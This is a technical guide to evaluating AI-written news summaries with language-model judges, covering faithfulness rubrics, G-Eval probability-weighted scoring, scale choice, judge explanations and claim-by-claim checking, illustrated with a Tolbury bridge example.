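The judge needs the whole source to score faithfulness. If the evaluator cuts off the second half of a long article, every detail in the summary from that half will look invented.

SummEval has two wordings for this criterion, which it calls consistency. The paper defines a consistent summary as one that contains only statements the source entails. On the raters' form, the summary should reproduce all facts accurately and "not make up untrue information". Suppose a summary correctly gives the construction date of the Tolbury bridge, but the article does not mention the date. This addition fails the paper's definition, but a rater using the form might look up the date, find that it is correct and leave the score alone. "Untrue" may also lead a judge to mark down a summary that correctly repeats the article's £4 million repair cost, if the judge has information that the real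 cost was different. And "all facts" could suggest that a summary must leave nothing out.

Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025) avoid these problems in *OPENLGAUGE* by asking the judge only whether the source supports the facts in the summary. By their definition, a consistent summary "should not contain facts that are not supported by the source text", and they apply this to additions whether they are true or false. Their prompt also forbids the judge from using outside knowledge.

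A rubric for news still needs to explain what counts as "supported". Rewording and correct arithmetic on the source's figures are acceptable. If an article dated 3 March says the bridge reopened "yesterday", a report may say it reopened on 2 March. Attribution needs more care. When the source says the council puts the cost at £4 million, a report that states the figure as fact makes a stronger claim than the source did.

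Omissions normally belong under another criterion, such as SummEval's relevance. They affect faithfulness when they change the meaning of what remains. If a bridge has reopened only to pedestrians, a report that just says it has reopened will mislead drivers.

The scores should depend on how serious the errors are as well as how many there are. A report with one wrong death toll may be worse than one with three small errors in job titles. A 5 can mean that the source supports every statement, and a 3 can mean that the central facts match but a secondary detail does not. A 1 is for a report that changes the central event or invents much of the story.

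### When the source is only a headline or a brief

Suppose someone gives a model the headline "Tolbury bridge reopens after £4 million repairs" and asks for 300 words. The model has to add names, quotations and background that are not in the headline. If the judge requires the headline to support every statement, even the best report will get a 1.

Rubrics for story writing, the nearest case, use a weaker criterion than faithfulness. Kartáč and colleagues include relevance to the writing prompt in their story criteria, but not faithfulness. Anand and colleagues divide relevance into adherence to the topic, the type of text and any explicit instructions. Factual errors do not lower their relevance score, but a response loses marks if it makes no attempt to provide real or verifiable information that the prompt asks for.

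For news written from a headline, faithfulness can mean that the report presents every claim in the headline and contradicts none of them. If the headline says that a bridge has reopened and gives the cost, a report that does this throughout would score 5, one that changes or drops a secondary claim such as the cost would score 3, and one in which the bridge stays closed would score 1. The same scale works for deliberately invented news.

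A report can score 5 on this scale even if it quotes a mayor who does not exist. The evaluator should therefore give the score a different name, such as "faithfulness to the brief", and not average it with scores for reports written from full sources.

### Keeping the criteria apart

The designers of POLLUX checked their criteria for overlap before anyone scored a text. Panels of experts proposed criteria, and five of the study's authors then compared all 231 pairs of 22 general ones. When at least three of the five thought that two criteria were correlated, they generally merged them, which left 13. *Eye of Judgement* reports that no two criteria had a correlation stronger than 0.13, positive or negative, in the experts' ratings of the same texts. Most POLLUX criteria have only three possible scores, which may also have kept the correlations low. An evaluator with three criteria can copy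 the method with little effort by listing typical faults and asking several colleagues which criterion each fault belongs to.

Kartáč and colleagues tell the judge to identify only errors that concern the current criterion, and their prompt names other criteria it must ignore. When they removed all their rules, including the ban on outside knowledge, the effect differed between models and criteria, but on average the judges' correlation with human scores fell, by up to 5.6 percentage points. Because they removed the rules together, the result does not show how much any one instruction to ignore a criterion contributes.

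### A number, a list of questions or marked errors

The simplest judge returns one number for each criterion. This takes little compute, but the number does not show what was wrong with the text, and different models may give a 3 to text of different quality.

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaces the judge's numerical rating with yes/no questions. People first divide each criterion into parts and write a question for each part. GPT-4o then adds variants and more detailed versions, and removes questions that are redundant or belong under another criterion. For SummEval, this produced 23 questions on coherence, 29 on faithfulness and 33 on fluency. A text's score is the share of questions the judge answers "yes".

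They compared this method with the 1 to 5 scale of G-Eval, using 12 models as judges. Averaging their published results across the models gives these Spearman correlations with human ratings on SummEval. The last two columns show how well the judges agreed with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Criterion | Correlation, 1 to 5 | Correlation, yes/no | Alpha, 1 to 5 | Alpha, yes/no |
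|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Faithfulness | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Fluency | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

The questions helped a good deal with coherence and fluency but little with faithfulness. With GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge of faithfulness, the single number did slightly better than the questions (0.65 against 0.62).

The comparison also favours the questions in two ways. Lee and colleagues took one answer per text from G-Eval, which normally averages 20 answers. A share of 23 answers can also take 24 values, whereas a single score can take only five. Finer scores produce fewer ties, which alone can raise a rank correlation.

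Individual questions need to be written as carefully as definitions. One of the three original coherence questions is whether the summary's point of view is consistent with the source, which is a matter of faithfulness. Weighting the questions equally is also a problem, because a report with an invented death toll might fail only a few of the 29 faithfulness questions and still score above 0.8. Lee and colleagues add that yes/no answers suit long texts poorly, since the first half of an article may be clear and the second half confused.

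A third method asks the judge to mark the errors. In OpeNLGauge, by Kartáč and colleagues, five open-weight models each list the exact words that are wrong, explain the problem and rate its severity from 1 to 5. Each model then gives the text an overall label from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent", and the final score is the average of the five. A sixth model merges the lists of errors. Kartáč and colleagues chose words for the overall scale because they thought models might interpret them more easily than numbers. They first used words for severity too, but switched to numbers because models sometimes confused the two scales.

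Marked errors are the most useful result for an editor, who can go straight to the sentence and check it, but the judges sometimes mark errors wrongly. Five experts examined the errors that OpeNLGauge marked in 40 basketball reports written from match data. They found that 83% of the marked errors were real and 63% of the explanations were fully correct. For a smaller, cheaper model trained on the system's output, the figures were 72% and 39%. These percentages do not show how many errors the judges missed. The models also tended to produce very long lists of errors for longer texts, and for stories the researchers set a limit of eight errors.

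Marking errors works best for faithfulness, because each statement is either supported by the source or not. Coherence problems are harder to mark, since a badly ordered article may contain no single faulty phrase. For coherence and fluency, a numeric scale with clear descriptions of the scores is a reasonable start, and a short list of questions is worth trying if judges disagree.

### How long the scale should be

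Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the range of the scale affects how closely LLM judges agree with people. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, with 25 from SummEval. The researchers compared the students' average score for each item with the LLM judges' average using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and, like alpha, falls if one side is consistently harsher.

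| Scale | All 150 items | 25 SummEval items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.582 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.463 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.567 |

The 0 to 5 scale did best overall, and 0 to 10 did worst. For news summaries, the gap between 0 to 5 and 0 to 100 is too small to support a firm conclusion with 25 items, and the average distance between human and LLM scores was slightly smaller on the 0 to 100 scale. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, 0 to 10 did best.

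The study did not test a 1 to 5 scale or POLLUX's three-point scale. Raters could also give fractions such as 3.5 on every scale, so the results concern a scale's range more than its number of steps. They give an evaluator some reason to avoid a 0 to 10 scale, but none to abandon 1 to 5. The POLLUX designers preferred 0, 1 and 2 because people readily understand these as inadequate, acceptable and excellent. Three steps may be enough to compare systems across many texts, but they will produce many ties between individual reports.

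Changing the scale later is risky. Li and colleagues also compared each judge's scores with its own scores on other scales, all converted to the same range. On SummEval, the agreement was 0.895 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.597 for a small Mistral model. An evaluator who switches from a 1–5 scale to a 0–100 scale therefore cannot just rescale the old scores, and has to compare the judge with human raters again.

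### Cues in the rubric text

A judge may also respond to the wording of the rubric more than to the text it is scoring. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) studied this with medical conversations and research questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether answers met pass-or-fail criteria specific to each item. A classifier trained on the criteria alone, without the answers, predicted the verdicts better than chance, even after correcting for some verdicts being more common.

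This result could be explained by some criteria being harder to meet than others. Answers will fail a criterion requiring the correct first dose of a drug more often than one requiring a polite tone. Two further experiments are more worrying. In the first, the researchers gave the judge 493 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair written to satisfy the criterion and the other to violate it. The verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of the pairs. In the second, they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

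The judge was a small model, and another small model wrote the altered answers and criteria, some of which may not have had the intended meaning. A leading model would probably do better. The problem would also be different in a news rubric with fixed criteria, because every report would be scored against the same wording. That wording could not explain why one report scores higher than another, but it could raise or lower all the scores.

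Before using a new criterion, an evaluator can repeat the first experiment on a small scale by shuffling the sentences within each of a few good reports and checking that the coherence score falls. If the score hardly changes, the judge is not applying the criterion to the text.

### A complete rubric for a news report

This rubric is for a report written from an article, notes or data. The judge should receive one criterion at a time. The wording is new, so an evaluator should compare the judge's scores with human ratings before relying on them.

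#### Coherence

Show the judge only the report.

The judge rates coherence by how well the sentences fit together into an ordered whole. A reader should be able to tell what happened, who or what each sentence refers to, and how one point leads to the next. The news report may open with its most important fact and then go back in time.

- 5: The order makes sense throughout, every reference is clear, and no statement conflicts with another.
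- 3: A reader can follow the main story but has to puzzle over a jump, an unclear reference or a minor contradiction at one or two points.
- 1: A reader cannot work out the main story, because the sentences are disconnected or contradict each other on a central point.

Use 4 and 2 for reports that fall between these descriptions. Do not lower the score because you believe a name, date, figure or event is wrong or unlikely, if the rest of the report agrees with it. Ignore grammar and clumsy wording. Lower the score for missing information only if a reader cannot follow the report without it.

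#### Fluency

Show the judge only the report.

For fluency, the judge should rate how well formed and readable the individual sentences are. The score should depend on how much the problems disturb a reader, not on how many small faults the judge can find.

- 5: No sentence makes the reader pause.
- 4: There are a few small slips, but a reader passes over them easily.
- 3: Faulty grammar or unnatural wording makes the reader go back over several sentences, though their meaning is clear in the end.
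- 1: Most sentences are so broken or garbled that a reader can hardly understand them.

A report that falls between 3 and 1 gets a 2. False, implausible or unsupported statements do not lower the score. The order of the sentences and any contradictions between them do not affect it either. Plain language, necessary technical terms and ungrammatical speech inside quotation marks are not faults.

#### Faithfulness

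Show the judge the report and the complete source.

Rate whether the source supports what the report states. Treat the source as the only evidence, even if you believe it is wrong. Before rating, list every statement that the source contradicts or does not support, quoting the report's words. Accept rewording, accurate arithmetic on the source's figures, and dates that follow from the source's date. If the source attributes a claim to someone, the report must not present it as fact.

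- 5: The source supports every statement.
- 3: The central events, people and figures match the source, but the report changes or adds a secondary detail.
- 1: The report changes a central event, person or figure, or invents much of the story.

The judge should give a faithfulness score of 4 for a trivial mismatch with the source and 2 for several secondary errors that together give a misleading picture. It should not lower the score because the report repeats an error in the source, or raise it because an addition or correction is true. It should ignore the quality of the writing, and it should also ignore omissions unless they change the meaning of what remains. If the source is missing or breaks off, the judge should answer "cannot score" instead of giving a number.

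## Running the judge and computing a score with G-Eval

Once the rubric is ready, G-Eval has a language model rate each news text by filling in a form. The final score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Liu and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on models that are now well out of date, but researchers still reuse its prompts and formula.

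### The four parts of the prompt

The coherence prompt for news summaries has these parts, in this order:

1. The task introduction tells the judge that it will receive one summary of a news article and must rate it on one metric. It also asks the judge to "keep this document open while reviewing", as though it were a person with an instruction sheet.
2. The criterion names coherence, sets a scale of 1 to 5 and defines a coherent summary as well organised and more than "a heap of related information". It does not describe what deserves a 1, a 3 or a 5.
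3. The evaluation steps are a short numbered list that the model writes itself. Before any scoring, the evaluator gives the model the first two parts followed by the words "Evaluation Steps:", and the model continues. The evaluator then includes the same list in the prompt for every summary.
4. The form contains the article, the summary, the heading "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)" and the word "Coherence:" with nothing after it. The next thing the model writes should be the rating.

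Liu and colleagues call the third part "auto chain-of-thought". The model writes general instructions before it has seen any summary, and is then told to fill in the form with only a number. This differs from the usual meaning of chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons about the specific case before answering.

### From probabilities to a score

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a small piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, so each rating from 1 to 5 has its own probability when the model reaches the blank on the form.

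An evaluator who records only the rating that the model writes loses this information. Liu and colleagues noticed that one rating, such as 3, often dominates, and that models usually return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Many texts then get the same score. G-Eval instead multiplies each rating sᵢ by its probability p(sᵢ) and adds the results:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Suppose the judge is scoring a report on the Tolbury bridge for coherence, and the probabilities of ratings 1 to 5 are 0.02, 0.08, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15. The score is

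(0.02 × 1) + (0.08 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.45 × 4) + (0.15 × 5) = 3.63.

The judge gives a second report probabilities of 0.01, 0.04, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.30 for ratings 1 to 5. Both reports would tie if scored by their most likely rating, which is 4. The second report's weighted score is 4.04, which is higher than the first's.

Such small differences contain information. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models score pairs of chatbot answers from 1 to 9. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately and without an explanation, the most likely rating was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs. In those pairs, the weighted average picked the better answer with 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all models and settings, the weighted average was more accurate than the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons.

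The formula assumes that the five probabilities add up to 1. If they add up to only 0.90 because the model might write something else, the evaluator divides each of them by 0.90. The evaluator should also check that the total is high before dividing. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), the judge was instructed to answer with a single digit, and the probabilities of the five ratings always added up to at least 0.9997.

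Without such an instruction, the formula can use numbers that mean little. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) tested G-Eval's four SummEval prompts on seven models, and in all 44,800 cases the most likely next token was not a rating. A model may also write a space before the digit. If the space is a separate token, all five ratings start with the same token, and a program that reads only the first token gives every text the same score. Using the probability of the space and the digit together improved agreement with people in 19 of 28 combinations of model and criterion and reduced it in the other nine. An evaluator can catch these problems early by printing the most likely tokens where the rating should go for a few texts.

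### Models that do not reveal probabilities

GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities in 2023, so Liu and colleagues asked it for each rating 20 times and averaged the answers. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to 1. At that setting, the model chooses each rating in proportion to its probability.

For the first Tolbury report, 20 answers might consist of two 2s, six 3s, nine 4s and three 5s, for an average of 3.65. Another 20 might consist of one 1, one 2, seven 3s, eight 4s and three 5s, for an average of 3.55. With these probabilities, about two thirds of such averages fall within 0.2 of the exact score of 3.63. If two reports have exact scores only 0.1 apart and similar probabilities, averaging 20 ratings of each will put them in the wrong order about a third of the time.

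Random errors matter less across a whole dataset. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, found that using more than five ratings per text made little difference to the results. Five may therefore be enough to compare two news-writing systems over hundreds of reports, but choosing between two similar drafts takes many more ratings.

The temperature also has to be high enough for the answers to vary. At 0, the model would normally answer 4 every time for the first Tolbury report, and the average of 20 answers would be no more informative than a single answer. When Chiang and Lee lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.3, the correlation between G-Eval's coherence scores and human ratings fell from 0.45 to 0.36.

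Access to token probabilities depends on the provider. According to *MORABLES* (2025), OpenAI's interface supplied them for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, while Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and two reasoning models supplied none. A very unlikely rating may be missing from a top-20 list. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that also look at images, gives a missing rating a probability of 0.00001, which hardly affects the average. The same study shows that when the judge writes out its reasoning first, a program can mistake another digit, such as the 2 in "Step 2", for the rating. The easiest solution is to have the judge write "Score:" immediately before its rating.

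### Why breaking ties can lower Kendall's tau

Liu and colleagues found that weighting scores by their probability raised GPT-4's average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.502 to 0.514 but lowered its Kendall's tau from 0.446 to 0.418. They attribute the drop in tau to ties.

Weighted scores can lower tau-b even when they break most ties correctly, as an invented example shows. Sixteen summaries of one article make 120 pairs, and suppose people prefer one summary in every pair. A judge that gives whole-number ratings orders 60 pairs correctly and 20 incorrectly, and ties the other 40. Its tau-b is (60 − 20)/√(80 × 120), or 0.41. Weighted scores then break the 40 ties, 23 correctly and 17 incorrectly. The judge now has 83 pairs right and 37 wrong, so tau-b falls to (83 − 37)/120, or 0.38.

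Tau fell even though the weighted scores put more pairs in the right order than guessing would. Each tie the judge gives reduces one of the two terms under the square root, so a judge that ties the difficult pairs has a smaller denominator, which raises tau. If the weighted scores had broken 25 of the 40 ties correctly, tau would have risen to 0.42. Comparing two judges by tau is therefore misleading if one produces many more ties.

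### The results from 2023

These are the Spearman correlations that Liu and colleagues published for SummEval, calculated within each article and then averaged. UniEval, a smaller model trained specifically to evaluate text, was the best earlier method.

| Judge | Coherence | Faithfulness | Fluency | Relevance | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, full method | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.547 | 0.514 |
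| GPT-4, no probabilities | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.438 | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| GPT-4, no generated steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.403 | 0.538 | 0.500 |
| GPT-3.5, full method | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| GPT-3.5, no probabilities | 0.359 | 0.361 | 0.339 | 0.327 | 0.346 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |

The choice of model mattered more than using probabilities or generated steps. GPT-4 without one or the other still did much better than GPT-3.5 with both. GPT-4's lead over UniEval came mostly from relevance and faithfulness, and the two scored almost the same on coherence and fluency.

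The published figures are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. GPT-4's four correlations for the full method average 0.523, not the published 0.514. Chiang and Lee could not reproduce the published results from the code and GPT-4 responses that Liu and colleagues released. For fluency, they calculated a Kendall's tau of 0.457, not the published 0.378. They also found that the released fluency prompt used a scale of 1 to 3, although SummEval's human raters used 1 to 5, and that the fluency result did not use generated steps. The missing steps cast doubt on the table's largest benefit from generated steps, a rise in the fluency correlation from 0.403 to 0.455.

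Liu and colleagues also tested faithfulness on QAGS, a set of summaries that people had marked as consistent or inconsistent with their articles. GPT-4's scores had a Spearman correlation with the human labels of 0.685 on summaries from CNN/DailyMail, which stay close to the article's wording, and 0.537 on one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, which rephrase more. GPT-3.5's correlations were 0.516 and 0.406. BARTScore, an older method, almost matched GPT-4 on the first group with 0.680 but fell to 0.159 on the second, so good results on summaries that stay close to the source are weak evidence that a judge can score rewritten news.

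With the QAGS prompt, the judge checks for "untruthful or misleading facts that are not supported by the source text". The word "untruthful" causes the same problem as "untrue" on SummEval's form, so an evaluator should remove it.

### Generated steps need checking

In G-Eval's generated steps for coherence, the judge reads the article, finds its main topic and key points, and checks whether the summary covers them and presents them in a clear and logical order. Only the order concerns coherence, since covering the key points is a matter of relevance, which the definition of coherence given to the model does not include.

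The faithfulness steps include looking for "factual errors that are not supported by the article", which could lead the judge to search for false statements instead of unsupported ones. In the paper's diagram of the method, the last coherence step mistakenly gives a scale of 1 to 10 with 5 as the highest score. The full prompt in the appendix has the correct scale.

Other generated steps add nothing to the criterion. For fluency, the steps Chiang and Lee used were to read the summary, evaluate its fluency and provide the rating. They observe that generated steps often just paraphrase the criterion.

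In a test with ChatGPT on SummEval, adding generated evaluation steps raised the correlation with human ratings for coherence, faithfulness and relevance but lowered it for fluency. On a dataset of dialogues, the steps made no significant difference to three criteria and lowered the correlation for the fourth, which measures whether a reply uses the facts supplied. The gains on SummEval may not carry over to a detailed rubric, since G-Eval's own criteria are so brief that almost any extra guidance could help.

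An evaluator can let the model draft the steps but should compare every line with the rubric, including its exclusion clauses. For the coherence rubric in the previous section, suitable steps would be:

1. Read the report from beginning to end without judging whether its claims are true.
2. Find each place where a jump, an unclear reference or a contradiction would make a reader stop.
3. Choose the score whose description best fits the report as a whole.

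The wording should then stay fixed, because texts scored with different steps are not strictly comparable.

### Should the judge explain its score?

G-Eval's form lets the judge answer only with a number. Chiang and Lee compared this with having ChatGPT explain its rating afterwards and with having it write an analysis first. For this comparison, they averaged 20 answers per summary and left out the generated steps. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with GPT-3.5 as a preliminary experiment in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings on SummEval, with Chiang and Lee's figure first and Hu and colleagues' second.

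| What the judge writes | Coherence | Faithfulness | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.34, 0.44 | 0.33, 0.35 | 0.36, 0.36 | 0.35, 0.45 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.47, 0.44 | 0.45, 0.37 | 0.51, 0.48 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.64, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.57 | 0.48, 0.41 | 0.44, 0.50 |

Both studies found that asking the judge for only a score worked worst. Asking it to analyse before scoring worked best for coherence, faithfulness and fluency, but the studies got different results for relevance.

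Surprisingly, an explanation written after the score helps, even though the model has already chosen the rating by then. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its rating may choose one that is easier to defend. The wording of the request may also matter by itself. When they asked how coherent the summary was without restricting the answer, ChatGPT still mostly replied with just a number, but the correlation for coherence rose from 0.34 to 0.46.

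By contrast, Wang and colleagues later found that, with the weighted average, their judges were usually more accurate without an explanation. The difference was small for GPT-4o, whose accuracy on one benchmark was 88.0% without an explanation and 87.4% with one, but larger for a small Llama model, at 79.3% and 72.7%. After writing an explanation, a model tends to put most of the probability on one rating, so averaging adds little.

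The two findings may be compatible. Wang and colleagues had each judge write a single explanation, while Chiang and Lee averaged the ratings from 20 answers, each with its own analysis. If those analyses reached different conclusions, the average would still reflect the judge's uncertainty. Hu and colleagues' results fit this account. When the judge wrote its analysis before the rating, their average correlation was 0.52 with several answers sampled at temperature 1, but 0.43 at temperature 0.

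For a judge whose probabilities are available, a weighted score without an explanation is the cheapest method to try first. For other judges, a short analysis before the rating is a good choice if the evaluator averages several answers. Chiang and Lee found that a judge that writes an analysis first follows the criteria more closely, so mistakes in the rubric do more harm. Their correlations fell significantly when they used G-Eval's fluency criteria with the wrong scale.

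Adding scored examples to the prompt did not help overall. In Hu and colleagues' test, the average correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.37 with one example and was 0.49 with five.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, even if the prompt asks for only a score. Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, ran G-Eval's prompts on reasoning models and on similar non-reasoning models. The table shows Kendall's tau on SummEval, first for the non-reasoning model and then for the reasoning model.

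| Ordinary and reasoning model | Coherence | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 | 0.46, 0.38 | 0.33, 0.57 | 0.36, 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, R1 Qwen 32B | 0.37, 0.29 | 0.45, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, R1 Llama 70B | 0.49, 0.38 | 0.29, 0.23 | 0.28, 0.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini (high effort) | 0.32, 0.48 | 0.43, 0.24 | 0.26, 0.31 |

Reasoning seems likely to help most with faithfulness, where the judge has to check one statement after another. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) supports this with individual cases, mostly outside news, in which reasoning helped when a judge had to verify something explicitly and did harm when it brought in irrelevant considerations. The first two rows of the table fit that pattern, but o3-mini did the opposite, with better results for coherence and much worse results for faithfulness. GPT-4o-mini is only a presumed counterpart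 to o3-mini, so the last row may reflect other differences between the two models.

More reasoning effort does not reliably improve scoring either. Larionov and colleagues got almost the same average from o3-mini at low, medium and high effort. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's agreement with human scores rose from 0.701 with no reasoning to 0.760 at low effort, and barely rose after that. For the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, agreement fell from 0.750 to 0.700.

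Running the judge at higher effort can make its scores more repeatable. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges from two model families gave nearly the same average scores at every effort level. But when GPT-5.6 Luna scored the same answer repeatedly, its scores varied less than half as much at high effort as at low effort. This consistency helps when a single score decides whether to publish a report, although averaging several cheaper low-effort ratings may achieve the same thing.

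### One criterion per call or the whole rubric at once

G-Eval scores one criterion at a time, so three criteria take three model calls per text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured what this costs and whether it improves accuracy in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Three inexpensive current models judged the same texts twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with all criteria in a single call. The texts came from nine datasets with human judgments, including essays, dialogues and chatbot answers, but no news summaries.

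Of the 27 comparisons, one for each model on each set, only four showed a clear difference in accuracy. The whole rubric was more accurate in two, by 5.9 and 6.1 percentage points, both on essays by language learners. Separate calls were more accurate in the other two, by 5.3 and 4.5 points, on long answers and chatbot replies. The two methods were within five points in another 16 comparisons, and the remaining seven were inconclusive.

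Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This is mainly because a judge has to write a verdict and an explanation for each criterion, whether in one call or several. Providers also charge less for the opening of a prompt if they have recently processed the same words. Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion before the text, so Luna's calls could get this discount only on the general instructions. Putting the article and report first might save more, but the evaluator would need to check that the new order does not change the scores.

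Other evidence on accuracy is mixed. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell if a response followed instructions, found that judging each checklist item in a separate call was more reliable than judging the whole checklist at once. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) found a case where combining questions helped. Luna judged explanations of why a request had been refused. It rated the quality of an explanation with valid advice above that of one without at a rate of 0.94 when the same prompt had already asked whether the advice would work, and 0.89 when it rated quality alone.

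The earlier question evidently influenced the quality rating. This was useful because the researchers wanted to identify valid advice, but in a news rubric it would be a disadvantage if finding an unsupported statement also lowered the fluency score.

Separate calls also let the evaluator include the source only in the faithfulness prompt, as the rubric in the previous section requires. An evaluator on a small budget could score coherence and fluency in one call and faithfulness in another, after checking on a sample that the combined call gives scores similar to those from separate calls.

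### How far to trust the explanation

An explanation can affect the score only if the judge generates it before the score, and even then other factors may also influence the rating.

Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, tested this with judges that, like those in OpeNLGauge, list and rate errors before giving an overall score. The researchers edited the judge's error notes and had it give the overall score again. The table shows how often the score changed on SummEval.

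| Change to the judge's notes | Nemotron 70B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity raised by two points | 28% | 68% | 51% |
| Explanation rewritten to sound more severe | 44% | 60% | 33% |
| Both | 61% | 79% | 68% |
| A critical error added | 66% | 71% | 50% |

The added error covered the whole summary, had the maximum severity and came with an explanation that it completely compromised the text's quality, but Qwen's score stayed the same half the time. Removing errors from the list occasionally lowered a score.

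Some of this behaviour is reasonable. The judge could still read the summary, so it may have been right to ignore an error that wasn't there, and a text already scored 1 could not go lower. Even so, the results show that the notes only partly determine the score. An editor who reads that a report lost marks for one serious error cannot assume that fixing it would raise the score.

Explanations can also change for reasons unrelated to the text. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small models compare pairs of summaries, each labelled as written by a language model or an older method. Swapping the labels substantially changed the explanations, even when the verdict stayed the same. In another test, the judges saw the wrong labels and then the correct ones for the same summaries, and they changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts.

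This fell to between 5% and 22% when the judges had to quote evidence for each criterion, then score from those notes alone. Larger models may be less affected, but an evaluator can avoid this problem by removing any information about who or what wrote a text.

If the explanation must fully account for the score, a program can calculate the score from the listed errors by a fixed rule, such as subtracting points for each error according to its severity. Terentowicz and colleagues point out that TIGERScore does this but agrees less well with human ratings.

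## Scoring faithfulness, including to sources the judge believes false

Claim-by-claim scoring shows which statements the judge checked, which a single faithfulness score for the whole report does not. The judge splits the report into separate claims, looks for the relevant passage in the source for each one, and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. A program then turns the labels into a score.

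### One report, claim by claim

Suppose the Tolbury newspaper published this article:

> Tolbury Bridge reopened on Tuesday after £4 million of repairs. The council closed it in January, when divers found cracks in a pier. Councillor Ann Reed expects the work to keep the bridge safe for 30 years.

A model wrote this report from it:

> Tolbury Bridge, which dates from 1931, reopened on Tuesday after £4 million of repairs. Divers found cracks in a pier in March. The work will keep the bridge safe for 30 years.

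| Claim in the report | Passage in the article | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge dates from 1931. | None | Not mentioned |
| The bridge reopened on Tuesday. | "reopened on Tuesday" | Supported |
| The repairs cost £4 million. | "repairs costing £4 million" | Supported |
| Divers found cracks in a pier. | "divers found cracks in a pier" | Supported |
| They found the cracks in March. | "in January" | Contradicted |
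| The work will keep the bridge safe for 30 years. | "Councillor Ann Reed expects" | Not mentioned as a fact |

The cost counts as supported although the true figure was £6 million. The last claim does not, because the report states a councillor's expectation as fact. Three of the six claims are supported, so the score is 0.5.

*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) used this kind of score for summaries of 6,370 BBC articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo listed the facts in each summary and then checked each fact against the article. To test the judge, it also checked each fact against the summary it came from, which should support all of them. On average, it found support for only 87% to 94% of the facts, depending on who or what had written the summaries. Scores against the articles ranged from 0.85 to 0.90 for the seven summarization systems, so the judge's errors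 were larger than the differences between systems. The model is old, but the test needs few resources and works with any judge.

How a judge splits the text into claims also affects the score. If it keeps "Divers found cracks in a pier in March" as one claim, the same report has two supported claims out of five and scores 0.4. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22 claims per article and Gemma 27B extracted 14. An evaluator comparing two news-writing systems should therefore use the same model and prompt to split both sets of reports.

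Splitting can lose meaning too. If a report says the council closed the bridge because of the cracks, the article may support both the closure and the cracks but give a different reason for the closure. The guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore require claims to preserve causes, time order, comparisons, conditions and attribution. Outright mistakes seem rare. In a manual check of 410 claims for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), one claim misstated its text, 13 made no sense on their own and three others were missing. Those texts were biographies and answers about science and geography, which may be easier to split than news full of quotations.

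### From labels to a score

Scoring by the share of supported claims gives partial credit. Under a strict rule, a single unsupported claim makes the whole text unfaithful, so the Tolbury report scores 0.

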